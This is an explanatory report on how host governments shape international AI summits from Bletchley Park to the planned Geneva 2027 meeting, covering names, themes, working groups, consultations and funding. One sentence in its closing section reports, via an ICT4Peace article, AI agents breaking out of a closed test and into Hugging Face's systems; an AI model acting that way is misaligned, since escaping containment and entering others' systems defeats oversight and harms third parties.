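# What host countries decide at AI summits: names, themes, guest lists and outcome documents

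## How AI summits are run without a charter

Since November 2023, governments have held international summits on artificial intelligence, first at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Ministers and heads of government attend, along with executives of the large AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. They discuss the risks and benefits of AI and how governments should respond, and many of the governments sign a joint statement at the end.

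AI summits have no treaty or organisation behind them. The host government convenes each summit, invites the guests and runs the preparations, sometimes with a second government as co-host or co-chair.

| Date | Place | Official name | Host | Co-host or co-chair | Countries (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom | none | 28 and the EU |
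| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea | United Kingdom | 27 and the EU |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | France | India | over 100 |
| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | India | none | over 100 |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | Switzerland | United Arab Emirates, by its own account | – |
| 2028 (announced) | United Arab Emirates | – | United Arab Emirates | – | – |

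The figures in the last column do not all measure the same thing, because nobody keeps a common count. The Bletchley figure comes from the list of countries represented in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The Seoul figure is the number of governments behind the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), in "The World and Japan" Database, an archive at two Tokyo universities. The Paris and New Delhi figures are less precise. Participants came to Paris from over 100 countries, according to the closing statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, has a similar figure for New Delhi.

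Sources can disagree about who took part in even a small summit. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford policy memo that drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, gives the same 28 participants for Seoul as for Bletchley. The Seoul ministers' statement includes Mexico and New Zealand but omits Brazil, China and Ireland, which were all at Bletchley. Both counts may be right, because attending a summit and signing its statement are separate acts.

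### What the series lacks

The AI summits can be compared with standing forums, which have settled members and procedures that outlast any one chair. Examples include the G20, a group of large economies, and the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate and adopt EU laws. Such forums often have a rotating presidency, in which members take turns as chair for a fixed term and usually know well ahead who comes next.

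The AI summit series has no such rota. It also has no charter, the founding text in which a forum's members set its purpose, membership and procedure. Without one, no government is a member or can demand a seat at the next meeting. There are no written rules for how a summit adopts a text, whether one objection can block it, or how often summits should take place. The gaps so far have run from under seven months to a year, and Geneva will come sixteen months after New Delhi. The series has no common budget that governments pay into, and no secretariat, a permanent staff that prepares meetings and keeps the records whoever is in the chair.

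The lack of a secretariat shows in how the summits' records are kept. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit, and the UK government recorded this at the foot of its own web page. Lists of past summits also differ. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) counts Geneva as the fifth in the series. In a September 2026 speech, Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge of the Geneva summit, named Britain, France and India as earlier venues but not Seoul, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

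Some standing forums also lack some of these structures. Velasco and colleagues describe the G7 as relying on a small administrative team that changes with each presidency. The G20 relies on a troika, in which the previous, current and next chairs work together. But both groups have a fixed membership and an accepted way of passing on the chair. The AI summits have neither, and hosts volunteer case by case.

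The AI summits began before there was any organisation to run them, which is unusual. States normally first sign a treaty or agreement creating an organisation, whose secretariat then convenes meetings, as happened with the annual UN climate conferences. Velasco and colleagues call any later move from AI summits to a permanent structure a "reverse" path. Governments had not taken that path by 2026. *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*, the Oxford Martin School's update written after New Delhi, still identifies the problems as informal governance, agendas driven by the host and an ad hoc secretariat. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics, makes much the same complaint in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*.

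### The promise to meet again

The closest the series comes to a founding text is one sentence at the end of the Bletchley Declaration: "We look forward to meeting again in 2024." Earlier in the declaration, the signatories listed "future international AI Safety Summits" among the places where they would continue to cooperate. They did not say who would convene the next meeting, who could attend or what it would be for.

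The UK government announced the next two summits in a separate press release. South Korea had agreed to co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France would hold the next in-person summit a year after Bletchley. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also records that participants agreed to return to unfinished questions at summits in those two countries. Nobody had the authority to fix the dates, so the hosts could move them without permission. The Korean meeting came a little late, with a full day of ministerial talks added to the leaders' virtual session, and the French summit took place after fifteen months rather than twelve.

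No later text gave the series a mandate, though the leaders at Seoul came nearest. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), they acknowledged the value of the summits as a "high-level forum" and looked forward to a third gathering in France. A day later, their ministers said they hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds for the most advanced AI models ready before the French summit. The ministers' statement carried work from one meeting to the next but contained no rules about the meetings themselves.

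The declarations after Seoul do less than the earlier ones to provide for the next summit in the series. The Paris signatories listed a summit in Kigali, a forum on AI ethics hosted by Thailand and UNESCO, the World AI Conference and the AI for Good summit as "next AI milestones" they looked forward to, but not the summit that India was about to host. The New Delhi Declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with 92 endorsers, does not mention a next summit, although the Swiss president announced the Geneva meeting in the same city on the day of the declaration. The series has therefore continued without any agreed text that obliges it to.

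### Where a host's authority comes from

No text empowers the host, and none is needed, because any state may call a meeting on any subject and invite whom it likes. Other states are free to stay away. In the chair's summary of the Bletchley summit, the UK government wrote that the summit "was convened by the UK" and cited no further authority.

The host's other powers come from its practical control of the event. It pays most of the bills or finds sponsors who do. It rents the hall and decides who gets badges and visas. Its officials book the speakers, circulate the agenda and write the first drafts of the summit's texts. Other governments have a say on the drafts, usually through a sherpa, the official who prepares a summit and negotiates its texts on behalf of a leader. But sherpas from the guest countries are responding to a text the host has already written.

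The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a "revised" draft of the New Delhi summit declaration, which officials in Brussels sent to member states' delegations on 10 February 2026, nine days before leaders met. The draft leaves the number of countries blank and lists the endorsers as "A", "B" and "C". Its wording is otherwise almost exactly what India published after the summit, including the Sanskrit mottoes. The label "revised" suggests that governments had already commented on an earlier version, so guests may well have shaped the host's draft before they arrived.

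Guests consent to a summit by attending and by signing its outcome document, and they can decline to do either. The United Kingdom and the United States are not among the Paris signatories, but both endorsed the New Delhi text a year later. Consent covers only one event and one document, so a government that signed at Bletchley did not agree to anything France or India might later do with the series.

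The choice of the next host is equally informal. In February 2026 the Emirati state news agency reported, in a story Aletihad ran as *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026), that the United Arab Emirates would host the 2028 summit and co-chair the 2027 one in Geneva. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, spoke in New Delhi of working with the Emirates as the 2028 host. But the Global Network Initiative treats both Emirati roles as unconfirmed, and its *Collective Stewardship* reports Swiss officials as saying only that the Emirates and Japan had expressed interest in hosting future summits. No body has the authority to confirm a host, so it is hard to say what would count as confirmation.

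### How Switzerland became a host

The Swiss preparations are well documented and show the order in which a host makes its decisions. Rösti attended the summits at Bletchley Park and Paris, and in Paris he told others that Switzerland would like to host one. On 25 June 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, announced in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) that it intended to hold a summit in Geneva. It told the foreign ministry and Rösti's ministry, which covers environment, transport, energy and communications, to begin work with India, the next host. Switzerland had then chosen a city and a year but had not published a theme.

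The Swiss government assumed in June 2025 that the summit would cost the federal budget nothing extra because existing funds, third-party contributions and sponsors would cover it, and it asked for a detailed budget by early 2026. On 28 January 2026 it reported that the funding was secure on roughly those terms. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) also states that a final decision would follow at the summit in Delhi, but the council did not say who would take it. Parmelin simply announced in New Delhi on 19 February that Geneva would host, according to the Swiss government's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026). India, the sitting host, cooperated beforehand and provided the venue for the announcement, which seems to be the closest the series comes to a handover procedure.

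After Switzerland's role as host became public, about 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society met in Zurich on 1 April at the Swiss government's invitation to discuss the summit's possible objectives and outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026). Rösti gave the summit's exact dates on 6 July at a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

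The Swiss Federal Council made the decisions on substance on 12 August 2026, almost fourteen months after the first statement of intent and ten months before the event. According to its announcement, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), it chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", put Rösti's ministry in the lead and appointed Fabiola Gianotti as Delegate. Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will coordinate the preparations, help shape the summit's direction and bring in prominent participants. Her role overlaps with a sherpa's, although the announced tasks do not include negotiating texts.

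The government put the cost of the main event at around 6 million Swiss francs and promised that sponsors would have no influence on the agenda or the political results. Rösti conceded in September that the budget was rather small but was confident the summit would succeed. Gerhard Andrey (2026), a Green member of the lower house, writes in the column *Parldigi direkt* that colleagues from every parliamentary group had backed a motion calling for a more ambitious summit and the money to match, and that the government hesitated at first but now recommends accepting it. A host that pays for its own summit has to justify the spending to its own parliament, and foreign governments have no vote on it.

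No foreign government had a formal vote on the other Swiss decisions either. A host prerogative, in this report, is a decision the host can make without anyone else's formal consent. The four that shape a summit most are the choice of its name, its themes, its guests and the documents to draft for its end. By August 2026 Switzerland had settled the name and overall theme of the Geneva summit. It had described the guests only by category, from governments to civil society, and the hoped-for results only as "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches".

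## How hosts name the summit

Each host has given its summit a new name, and none since the first has used the word "safety". No rule required them to keep the word, although South Korea and France had both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions future "AI Safety Summits".

### Five names and the reasons for them

The British government announced in June 2023 that it would hold a global summit on AI safety. As the sole convener, it could name the event the AI Safety Summit without anyone's agreement. The word "safety" was fairly new in diplomacy. Policy circles had until then focused on "AI ethics", according to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. "Safety" drew attention to the most advanced models and the danger that people might misuse or lose control of them. The name at first seemed likely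 to last. The British technology minister, Michelle Donelan, announced the next two hosts on the summit's opening day, and Reuters' *South Korea and France to host next two AI Safety Summits* used the British name for both events.

South Korea and the United Kingdom jointly announced the "AI Seoul Summit" on 12 April 2024 (Verdict, 2024). As co-hosts, they presumably both had to accept the name, so Seoul is the likeliest exception to the rule that a host names its summit alone. Neither seems to have explained the choice publicly, and they described the meeting differently. Donelan talked about safety in the UK government's press release, *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024), and its closing notes describe Seoul as the latest international summit "on AI safety". In the same release, the Korean science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, said he hoped for cooperation on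 innovation and inclusion as well.

Korean officials pressed that point as the summit approached. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy director of national security, told reporters that the agenda would expand to cover AI's positive aspects as well as its risks (Nam, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*). President Yoon Suk Yeol also spoke of widening the discussion from safety to innovation and inclusivity (Yoon, 2024, *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*). The two governments may have settled on a place name because it let the British go on presenting the meeting as a safety summit while the Koreans presented it as something broader.

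France explained its choice more openly. Soon after the Seoul meeting, CSIS reported that France had not yet published an agenda, but the title "AI Action Summit" was already public. On 19 July 2024, Tammy Haddad, the presenter of a Washington AI Network (2024) podcast, asked Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, why the name had changed. Bouverot thought "safety" tended to focus people on risks and so kept them from "being on the front foot". She also said that after two summits, the organisers wanted to show that "you're not just meeting to meet". She had already said that it was time to stop adding voluntary commitments and move to concrete actions.

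French officials described the name as their own decision, and their European partners had no say in it. France told EU ministers about the summit in a November 2024 note, *AI Action Summit* (Council of the European Union, 2024), but the note was for information only, under "any other business".

The meaning of "action" shifted as the summit approached. In the note to EU ministers, it meant producing things for public use, such as open-source tools against cyberattacks and standards for identifying AI-generated content. The organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* also promised a summit "focused on action". But in his speech at the end of the first day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), Macron said this "summit for action" expressed France's belief in progress, and much of the speech was about 109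 billion euros of investment in France. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* (2025) takes "action" to mean the adoption of AI. The word was broad enough to cover all these meanings, so the French government could choose the name early and decide later what to emphasise.

By autumn 2025, India was calling its summit the India AI Impact Summit. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, gave the official explanation on 8 December in CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025). He traced the name to Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who had repeatedly urged people not to look at AI with fear. "We have tried to move away from the emphasis on safety," Krishnan said, and towards what AI can do for human development.

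Krishnan also explained that the message suited India because white-collar jobs, which AI threatens most directly, make up a smaller share of employment there than in rich countries. Indian policymakers also see AI as a chance to skip stages of development that other countries had to go through. The reasons for the name were largely domestic, although Krishnan expected the message to appeal to other developing countries too.

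Switzerland returned to a place name. In January 2026 the Swiss Federal Council was still calling the event "AI Summit 2027". In June Katharina Frey, a senior adviser on AI at the Swiss foreign ministry, gave the official name as "Geneva AI Summit" in ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). She said the Swiss had chosen it because it fitted their country's "core values of neutrality".

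A city's name can also convey a message. When President Guy Parmelin offered to host the summit, he presented Geneva as a long-standing crossroads of global cooperation. Using the city's name also gave the government more time, because a host that wants a theme in its title has to choose one before announcing the title. Officials told ThePrint that they expected to unveil the theme in early July, but the Federal Council did not set it until seven weeks after the name became public.

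### What a name does

A summit's name is not binding, but for months it may be most of what outsiders know about the event, and governments and companies have to judge from it what they would seem to endorse by attending. A minister who attends a "Safety Summit" lends some support to the idea that AI is dangerous enough to need one. An "Action Summit" is an easier place for a company to launch a product. CSIS found that many of the companies that had signed safety commitments at Seoul had kept them by the Paris summit, but none presented its safety framework there. They talked about innovation and showed off new tools. This fit the summit's name, though the name can't be the whole reason, since the French government was also courting investors.

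Advocates also use a summit's name to judge which proposals will fit. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stronger AI safeguards, opened its recommendations for Paris by thanking Macron and Bouverot for clearly emphasizing action. It then cited progress at Bletchley and Seoul to argue for what Paris should do. The institute used the host's vocabulary but did not accept its priorities, and according to CSIS it later called on countries not to sign the Paris declaration.

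Officials can also build a programme around the name. The main initiative of India's "Impact" summit was a "Global Impact Challenge" for uses of AI in fields such as health, farming and climate, according to Trisha Ray's preview for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank (2025).

A new name also sets a host's event apart from the last one. Bouverot mildly criticized the first two summits with her remark about "meeting to meet", although she also praised them for bringing people together. Krishnan drew the contrast by listing the summits in order: Safety, Innovation, Action and now Impact. But no summit in the series had been called the "Innovation Summit". Krishnan used that label for Seoul, where innovation was one of three priorities and safety was another. The label makes it appear that the series left safety behind at its second meeting and that India's choice is the next step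 in a settled direction.

Other hosts have relabelled summits to suit themselves. In April 2024, weeks before the French title became known, the UK government described the coming French event as a further summit on AI safety. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications describes the whole series as summits "dedicated to AI governance", though none of the five names includes that phrase. The description suits a host that wants to promote international law and Geneva's role in diplomacy. No secretariat keeps an official history, so each government can describe the series in the way that leads most naturally to its own summit.

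Unlike AI summits, which hosts can name, the annual UN climate conferences are numbered. The 2025 meeting in Brazil was COP30, the thirtieth Conference of the Parties to the UN climate convention. The country that chairs the meeting can add a slogan but cannot change the name.

### The dispute over dropping "safety"

Critics saw the disappearance of "safety" from the summits' names as a sign that governments were giving it a lower priority. In *The AI Safety Summit process*, Whitfield (2024) called Seoul "a shift away from safety" and feared that France would put economic growth first. Shortly before the Paris summit, *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) reported that France's new title worried people working on AI safety. Afterwards the columnist Parmy Olson complained that the final statement did almost nothing to make AI safer, and wrote that the "clue was in the name."

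Ray objected to India's choice for a different reason, arguing that impact depends on safety. Her example is an AI system that advises small farmers on which crops to plant. If its developers train it to be accurate on average, it may fail in extreme weather, and a confident but wrong forecast could harm a farmer more than a tentative but correct one. Safety was one of India's seven announced themes, but Ray thought the other six depended on it.

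Defenders of the change answer that a summit about safety offered little to countries with other worries. In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, Pouget (2024) argued that many governments are most concerned about missing out on AI's opportunities, so openness and innovation inspire them more than a focus on future risks. Bouverot similarly said that people she met on her travels wanted access to computing power, data and practical training. She wanted countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia to know that they could take part.

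Suspicion of the dominant AI companies gave France another reason to dislike the word "safety". A government-appointed commission that Bouverot co-chaired had largely dismissed the gravest risks as hype. As Pouget reads its report, the commission suspected that talk of such risks helped to justify rules that would protect the dominant companies, most of them American. French officials who shared that suspicion saw "safety" as a term that served their competitors. But Pouget warned that other countries might suspect France of simply protecting its own AI companies.

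It is hard to show that the name "Safety Summit" kept anyone away. Brazil and China both attended the British summit and signed its declaration. Seoul dropped the word "safety" from the title, and attendance fell. Paris drew far more people, but the British had capped their summit at 100, according to CSIS, so the invitations explain the growth better than the title does. Some governments may still have felt that a safety summit was not for them, but attendance figures don't measure that.

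The critics' case looks weak if it rests on the title alone. Seoul's name didn't include "safety" either, yet ten countries and the EU agreed there that their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, should work together as a network. Japan, South Korea and Canada said they would set up their own institutes. CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that Seoul's extra topics had diluted the focus on safety, but that complaint wasn't about the name. The word is also missing from Geneva's name, but the Swiss Federal Council announced that "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI is part of one of the summit's two priorities. It isn't yet clear how much of the programme will cover it.

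The critics have a stronger case about Paris and New Delhi, because officials from both countries said they wanted to move away from a focus on safety or risk. The choice of names also weakens the defenders' case. If the only problem had been that "safety" put some countries off, France and India could have named their summits after the host cities, as South Korea and Switzerland did, but they chose words that promoted a different view of AI.

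AI safety institutes also dropped the word "safety" from their names. Days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In December 2025 the international network of safety institutes agreed to rename itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom, which had put "safety" in the title of the first summit, led the calls for that change, according to *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025). It needed the agreement of the network's other members.

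## How hosts set themes and working groups

A summit's programme has to be specific, even if its name is vague. Officials have to decide which subjects get time, who prepares each one and what goes into the final text. These decisions take a year or more, and the host's ministries make most of them.

### From a theme to a programme

Hosts usually start from what they want for themselves. In June 2025, before the Swiss government had agreed to hold a summit, two of its ministries gave it five reasons to do so, in internal papers that a freedom-of-information website later published (UVEK and EDA, *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz*, 2026). The summit would show off Swiss AI research and industry, let Switzerland build bridges between rival powers, strengthen Geneva as a home for international organisations, promote AI as a public good in the service of international law, and encourage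 Swiss companies to use AI more. The ministries worried that UN headquarters wanted to move parts of digital policy from Geneva to New York, and that Gulf states were trying to attract international organisations to their own cities.

Political leaders then choose a theme that suits these aims. They may consult the public or experts before or after choosing it. Officials divide the theme into tracks, each covering one subject in both the preparations and the summit programme. Each track has a lead, which may be an official, an outside expert or another government acting as co-chair. The leads hold meetings and collect ideas for projects or papers. Meanwhile, the organisers pick sessions from the proposals they receive, and the officials drafting the declaration take material from the tracks.

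Not every host goes through all these steps, but the early ones limit the later ones. If the host has set up a working group on safety, a government that wants to discuss how people might lose control of advanced AI can raise the subject there. Otherwise, that government first has to persuade the host that the subject belongs at the summit.

### What the five hosts chose

| Summit | Main themes or tracks | Place of risks from the most capable systems |
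|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | Four roundtables on risks from frontier AI and four on how to respond | The main subject |
| Seoul | Safety; innovation; inclusivity | One of three priorities |
| Paris | Public interest AI; future of work; innovation and culture; trust in AI; global AI governance | Mostly under trust, one of five tracks |
| New Delhi | Three "sutras" and seven "chakras", or working groups | Under Safe and Trusted AI, one of seven groups |
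| Geneva | Prosperity and progress for all; trustworthy, responsible and safe use | Presumably under the second of two priorities |

The British government focused its summit on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. On the first morning, participants divided into roundtables on four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unpredictable jumps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of using these models across society. In the afternoon they discussed what AI developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. The government had explained beforehand that it did not want to play down bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought that existing international and national processes could deal with them better.

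South Korea also held its own AI Global Forum in Seoul on the day the ministers met, so it had a separate programme to shape besides the one it shared with the United Kingdom.

France appointed a lead for each of its five tracks, under Bouverot:

- **Public interest AI:** Martin Tisné, head of the AI Collaborative, a philanthropic initiative
- **Future of work:** Sana de Courcelles of the International Labour Organization
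- **Innovation and culture:** Roxanne Varza, director of the Paris start-up campus Station F
- **Trust in AI:** Guillaume Poupard, former head of France's cybersecurity agency
- **Global AI governance:** Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs

Only Verdier was a serving diplomat, and none of the five represented India, the summit's co-chair. Outside experts can bring contacts and credibility that a ministry lacks, but these experts still owed their positions to the host. The Swiss ministries UVEK and EDA later judged that the focus of the Paris summit had moved away from risk and safety towards using AI in the public interest, and that the summit also served to present France as a centre of innovative technology.

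The Indian government gave its guiding principles and working groups Sanskrit names. The three sutras, or principles, were People, Planet and Progress, and the seven chakras were working groups based on them. Switzerland has set only a short theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and two priorities. The government's announcements in August 2026 mention no tracks or working groups. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, the framework is meant to leave room for new developments in AI. That is sensible because AI changes within months, but it means outsiders will learn late which subjects the programme will cover.

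### India's consultation and working groups

From 6 to 30 June 2025, about eight months before the summit, India used the government's citizen participation website to ask the public what the summit should cover. The government had already decided what kind of summit it would be. The invitation, MyGov's *Public Consultation* (2025), used the name "AI Impact Summit" and promised a "strategic shift" from action towards measurable results.

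The Indian government then organised the preparations around seven groups. Its Press Information Bureau described the groups' tasks just before the summit in *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

| Working group | Task |
|---|---|
| Human Capital | Fair access to AI skills and support for workers whose jobs change |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | AI designed for diverse and underserved communities |
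| Safe and Trusted AI | Transparency, accountability and shared safeguards |
| Science | AI in research, with wider participation across regions |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | AI that uses fewer resources and helps with climate resilience |
| Democratizing AI Resources | Fairer access to computing power, data and infrastructure |
| AI for Economic Development and Social Good | AI that raises productivity and supports development |

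India chaired every group alongside international co-chairs, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. In a December 2025 interview with CSIS, Krishnan said about 14 countries were co-chairs, or roughly two for each group. PIB counted over 100 countries that had engaged with the groups in some way.

The working groups were supposed to identify problems, share good practice and develop policy ideas, according to *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Chennai* (2026), a notice from Digital India, the Indian government's digital programme. A co-chair could press for a particular project, bring in its own experts or object to a sentence in the group's paper. Krishnan expected each of the seven themes to produce a paper that could guide policymakers.

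But the Indian government had already settled the name, the three principles and its own place at the head of every group. By December it was also describing the seven themes as the framework for everyone's work. A co-chair of the science group could influence what the summit offered scientists, but was poorly placed to argue that the summit needed an eighth group on, say, military AI, or that safety should take up half the programme. Some co-chairs may have argued for such changes in private, but India had no obligation to accept them.

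The schedule also favoured the host, because it left little time to reopen the choice of themes, even for a government that had joined the groups at the start. Krishnan said on 8 December that the groups would hold more meetings in the following weeks, partly online. The Chennai meeting took place on 10 January, five weeks before the summit opened. The third day of the summit began with a session on the groups' main results, according to Digital India's *India's vision for responsible innovation is guiding light for Global AI journey* (2026), and the leaders met the next day.

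India used the same themes to choose events. By early December the organisers had received more than 700 proposals for sessions. When Gregory Allen of CSIS asked how they would choose, Krishnan replied that the selected events would be oriented towards People, Planet and Progress and the subjects of the working groups. Almost any proposal about AI could fit one of these themes, so the organisers still had a great deal of discretion. The sessions ran alongside an exhibition, for which the organisers had planned 50,000 square metres. By December exhibitors had already booked more than that.

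Krishnan said he wanted a leaders' declaration that would underline the summit's key themes, and the headings of the New Delhi Declaration largely match the seven working groups. The groups the government chose in 2025 therefore gave negotiators an outline before they had agreed on any wording.

Safety had its own working group, but the government's account of it contains little about the most capable systems and does not mention loss of control or the misuse of advanced models. PIB described the group's focus as strengthening governments' capacity to govern AI and helping countries learn from one another. As examples, it listed Indian projects including 13 to develop tools on matters such as bias and transparency, a new AI Safety Institute, and a proposed programme to make AI affordable for informal workers, which has more to do with access than with safety.

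In the CSIS interview, Krishnan described the summit's main goals as increasing AI's benefits while containing its harms, making technology supply chains more resilient, including more people, and sharing AI resources more widely. When Allen asked at the end how the summit would achieve real impact, Krishnan talked about a clear agenda for each group in society, useful applications, and access to AI resources. Apart from the general remark about harms, he did not mention safety in either answer.

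India's themes also resembled its domestic programme. "Safe and Trusted" is the name of a pillar of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's funding programme for AI. PIB illustrated all seven summit themes with Indian projects, so the examples for an agenda meant to be international came from the host's own achievements, though some of them may interest other countries.

### Switzerland's consultation and sponsors

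Two private organisations ran the main public consultation for Geneva: GenAI Zürich, which holds an annual AI conference, and ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that works on technology and conflict. They set up an online form, *Shape Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy*, and promised to pass the answers on to the Swiss government. Government officials were closely involved. Ambassador Thomas Schneider of the communications office and Ambassador Markus Reubi of the foreign ministry helped moderate the accompanying roundtable in Zurich on 1 April 2026.

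The form had drawn 55 submissions by the time the organisers reported to a government advisory meeting on 13 April, and 52 of them answered the questions in substance. In GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), the organisers recommended limiting the summit to a few subjects and proposed five:

- trusted AI infrastructure, such as open models
- practical tools for governing AI
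- AI literacy and adoption
- human rights and humanitarian issues
- access and training for smaller states

Extreme risks from advanced AI were not on the list as a separate subject. Some people at the roundtable wanted to move the debate away from "risk rhetoric alone" and towards resilience and good practice. But the organisers warned that the findings were not statistically representative. Many respondents worked for Swiss companies, consultancies and universities, and others worked for firms such as Google, IBM and SAP. The consultation is therefore better evidence of what people in the Swiss AI sector wanted from the Geneva summit than of what people elsewhere wanted.

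The consultation's influence on the government's decisions is also hard to find. The idea behind "Bridging Innovation and Trust" was already in the ministries' June 2025 paper, about nine months before the roundtable. That paper argued that the summit would show Switzerland's commitment to digital governance that promotes "both trust and innovation" (in German, "sowohl Vertrauen als auch Innovation"). The phrase also sounds like a summary of the submissions, many of which praised Swiss neutrality and called for trustworthy AI that people could use. The consultation may have confirmed the idea, or affected plans for smaller parts of the programme.

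*Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027*, published by the Swiss trade promotion agency S-GE in November 2025, described human and fundamental rights as one focus of the summit. Human rights were also the first priority to emerge from an online workshop in May 2026 that the communications office co-hosted with the Global Network Initiative and an Indian university centre. More than 65 people took part, in groups covering Africa, Latin America, Asia, Europe and North America. Speaking at the UN in July for a coalition of about forty countries, Rösti said AI must be "firmly anchored" in human rights, La Télé reported. Human rights are not mentioned in either of the two priorities the government set in August, though they may still be covered under "trustworthy, responsible" use.

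Participants in both consultations asked for more openness about such choices. At the Zurich roundtable, several people wanted to know how the organisers would set the agenda and select participants. The North American group at the May workshop asked whether Switzerland could give civil society a formal role in setting the agenda and explain how civil society's suggestions influenced decisions. When the Swiss Federal Council announced the theme and priorities in August, it did not explain what it had taken from either consultation.

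The government has promised that sponsors will not influence the Geneva summit's direction, official agenda or political results. This matters because the summit depends heavily on outside funding. By around the end of 2025, cantons, companies, foundations, universities and civil society groups had pledged 2.5 million francs, half of the roughly 5 million budgeted at the time. Of this, 1.75 million was under contract or confirmed in writing, according to UVEK and EDA. The ministries sought Swiss funders first and required them to have a sufficient connection to the country.

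The promise leaves some room for influence. It covers the official agenda, but the ministries had planned from the start to spend their small budget on the core summit and let other organisations provide the surrounding programme. In September, Rösti said that Swiss business and research would be mainly responsible for the innovation half of the theme, while the state's part belonged under trust (Netzwoche). Some sponsors come from those sectors, and they have no need to buy a place on the agenda if the minister has already offered their sectors half of the theme. The August announcement also contains no procedure for checking whether the government keeps the promise.

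Since August, the most visible work on content has taken place in "Road to Geneva", a series of events and consultations before the summit. Other organisations can hold these events but need approval to join the official programme. One approved event was a conference near Lausanne on 10 November about how countries can avoid depending on American and Chinese AI, according to *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a notice from C4DT, a digital trust centre at the Swiss university EPFL.

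Pressure for a sharper focus has also grown. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit*, a collection of the foundation's articles and speeches, includes newspaper pieces from the autumn urging Switzerland to take up extreme AI risks. Andrey, who backs the parliamentary motion for a more ambitious summit, wrote on 25 November that Geneva should lay an international foundation for dealing with extreme risks, as already exists for nuclear energy and large banks. Andrey also wants common standards and independent testing, because developers still largely test their own models.

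### A narrow agenda or a broad one

Critics of the wider agendas argue that the series has given up what made it useful. Many organisations discuss skills, development or AI in farming, but Bletchley brought governments and leading AI companies together specifically to discuss the most capable systems. Events in 2026 have made that subject more pressing. An ICT4Peace article cites the OpenAI agents that broke out of a closed test that summer and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

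The programmes support part of this criticism. Risks from advanced AI were the main subject at Bletchley, one of three priorities at Seoul, part of one of five tracks at Paris and part of one of seven working groups at New Delhi. This comparison counts headings rather than time. New Delhi lasted five days and had room for many sessions, so its safety events may well have taken more time in total than Bletchley's roundtables.

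Ministers and company heads have less time. At Bletchley, the small group of guests spent the first day on frontier AI because the programme offered little else. In New Delhi, a minister could fill several days with other subjects. Krishnan's answers about the summit's goals also suggest that safety was not the topic the host most wanted guests to discuss.

Supporters of a broad agenda argue, as defenders of the new names do, that most governments have other worries. Most have no company building the most advanced models to supervise, but they do have to make decisions about surveillance, data centres and access to computing power. The Swiss ministries noted that industrialised countries dominated the first three summits and that, apart from India, few representatives came from the global South. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) credits New Delhi with prioritising questions that the earlier,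 safety-oriented summits had not.

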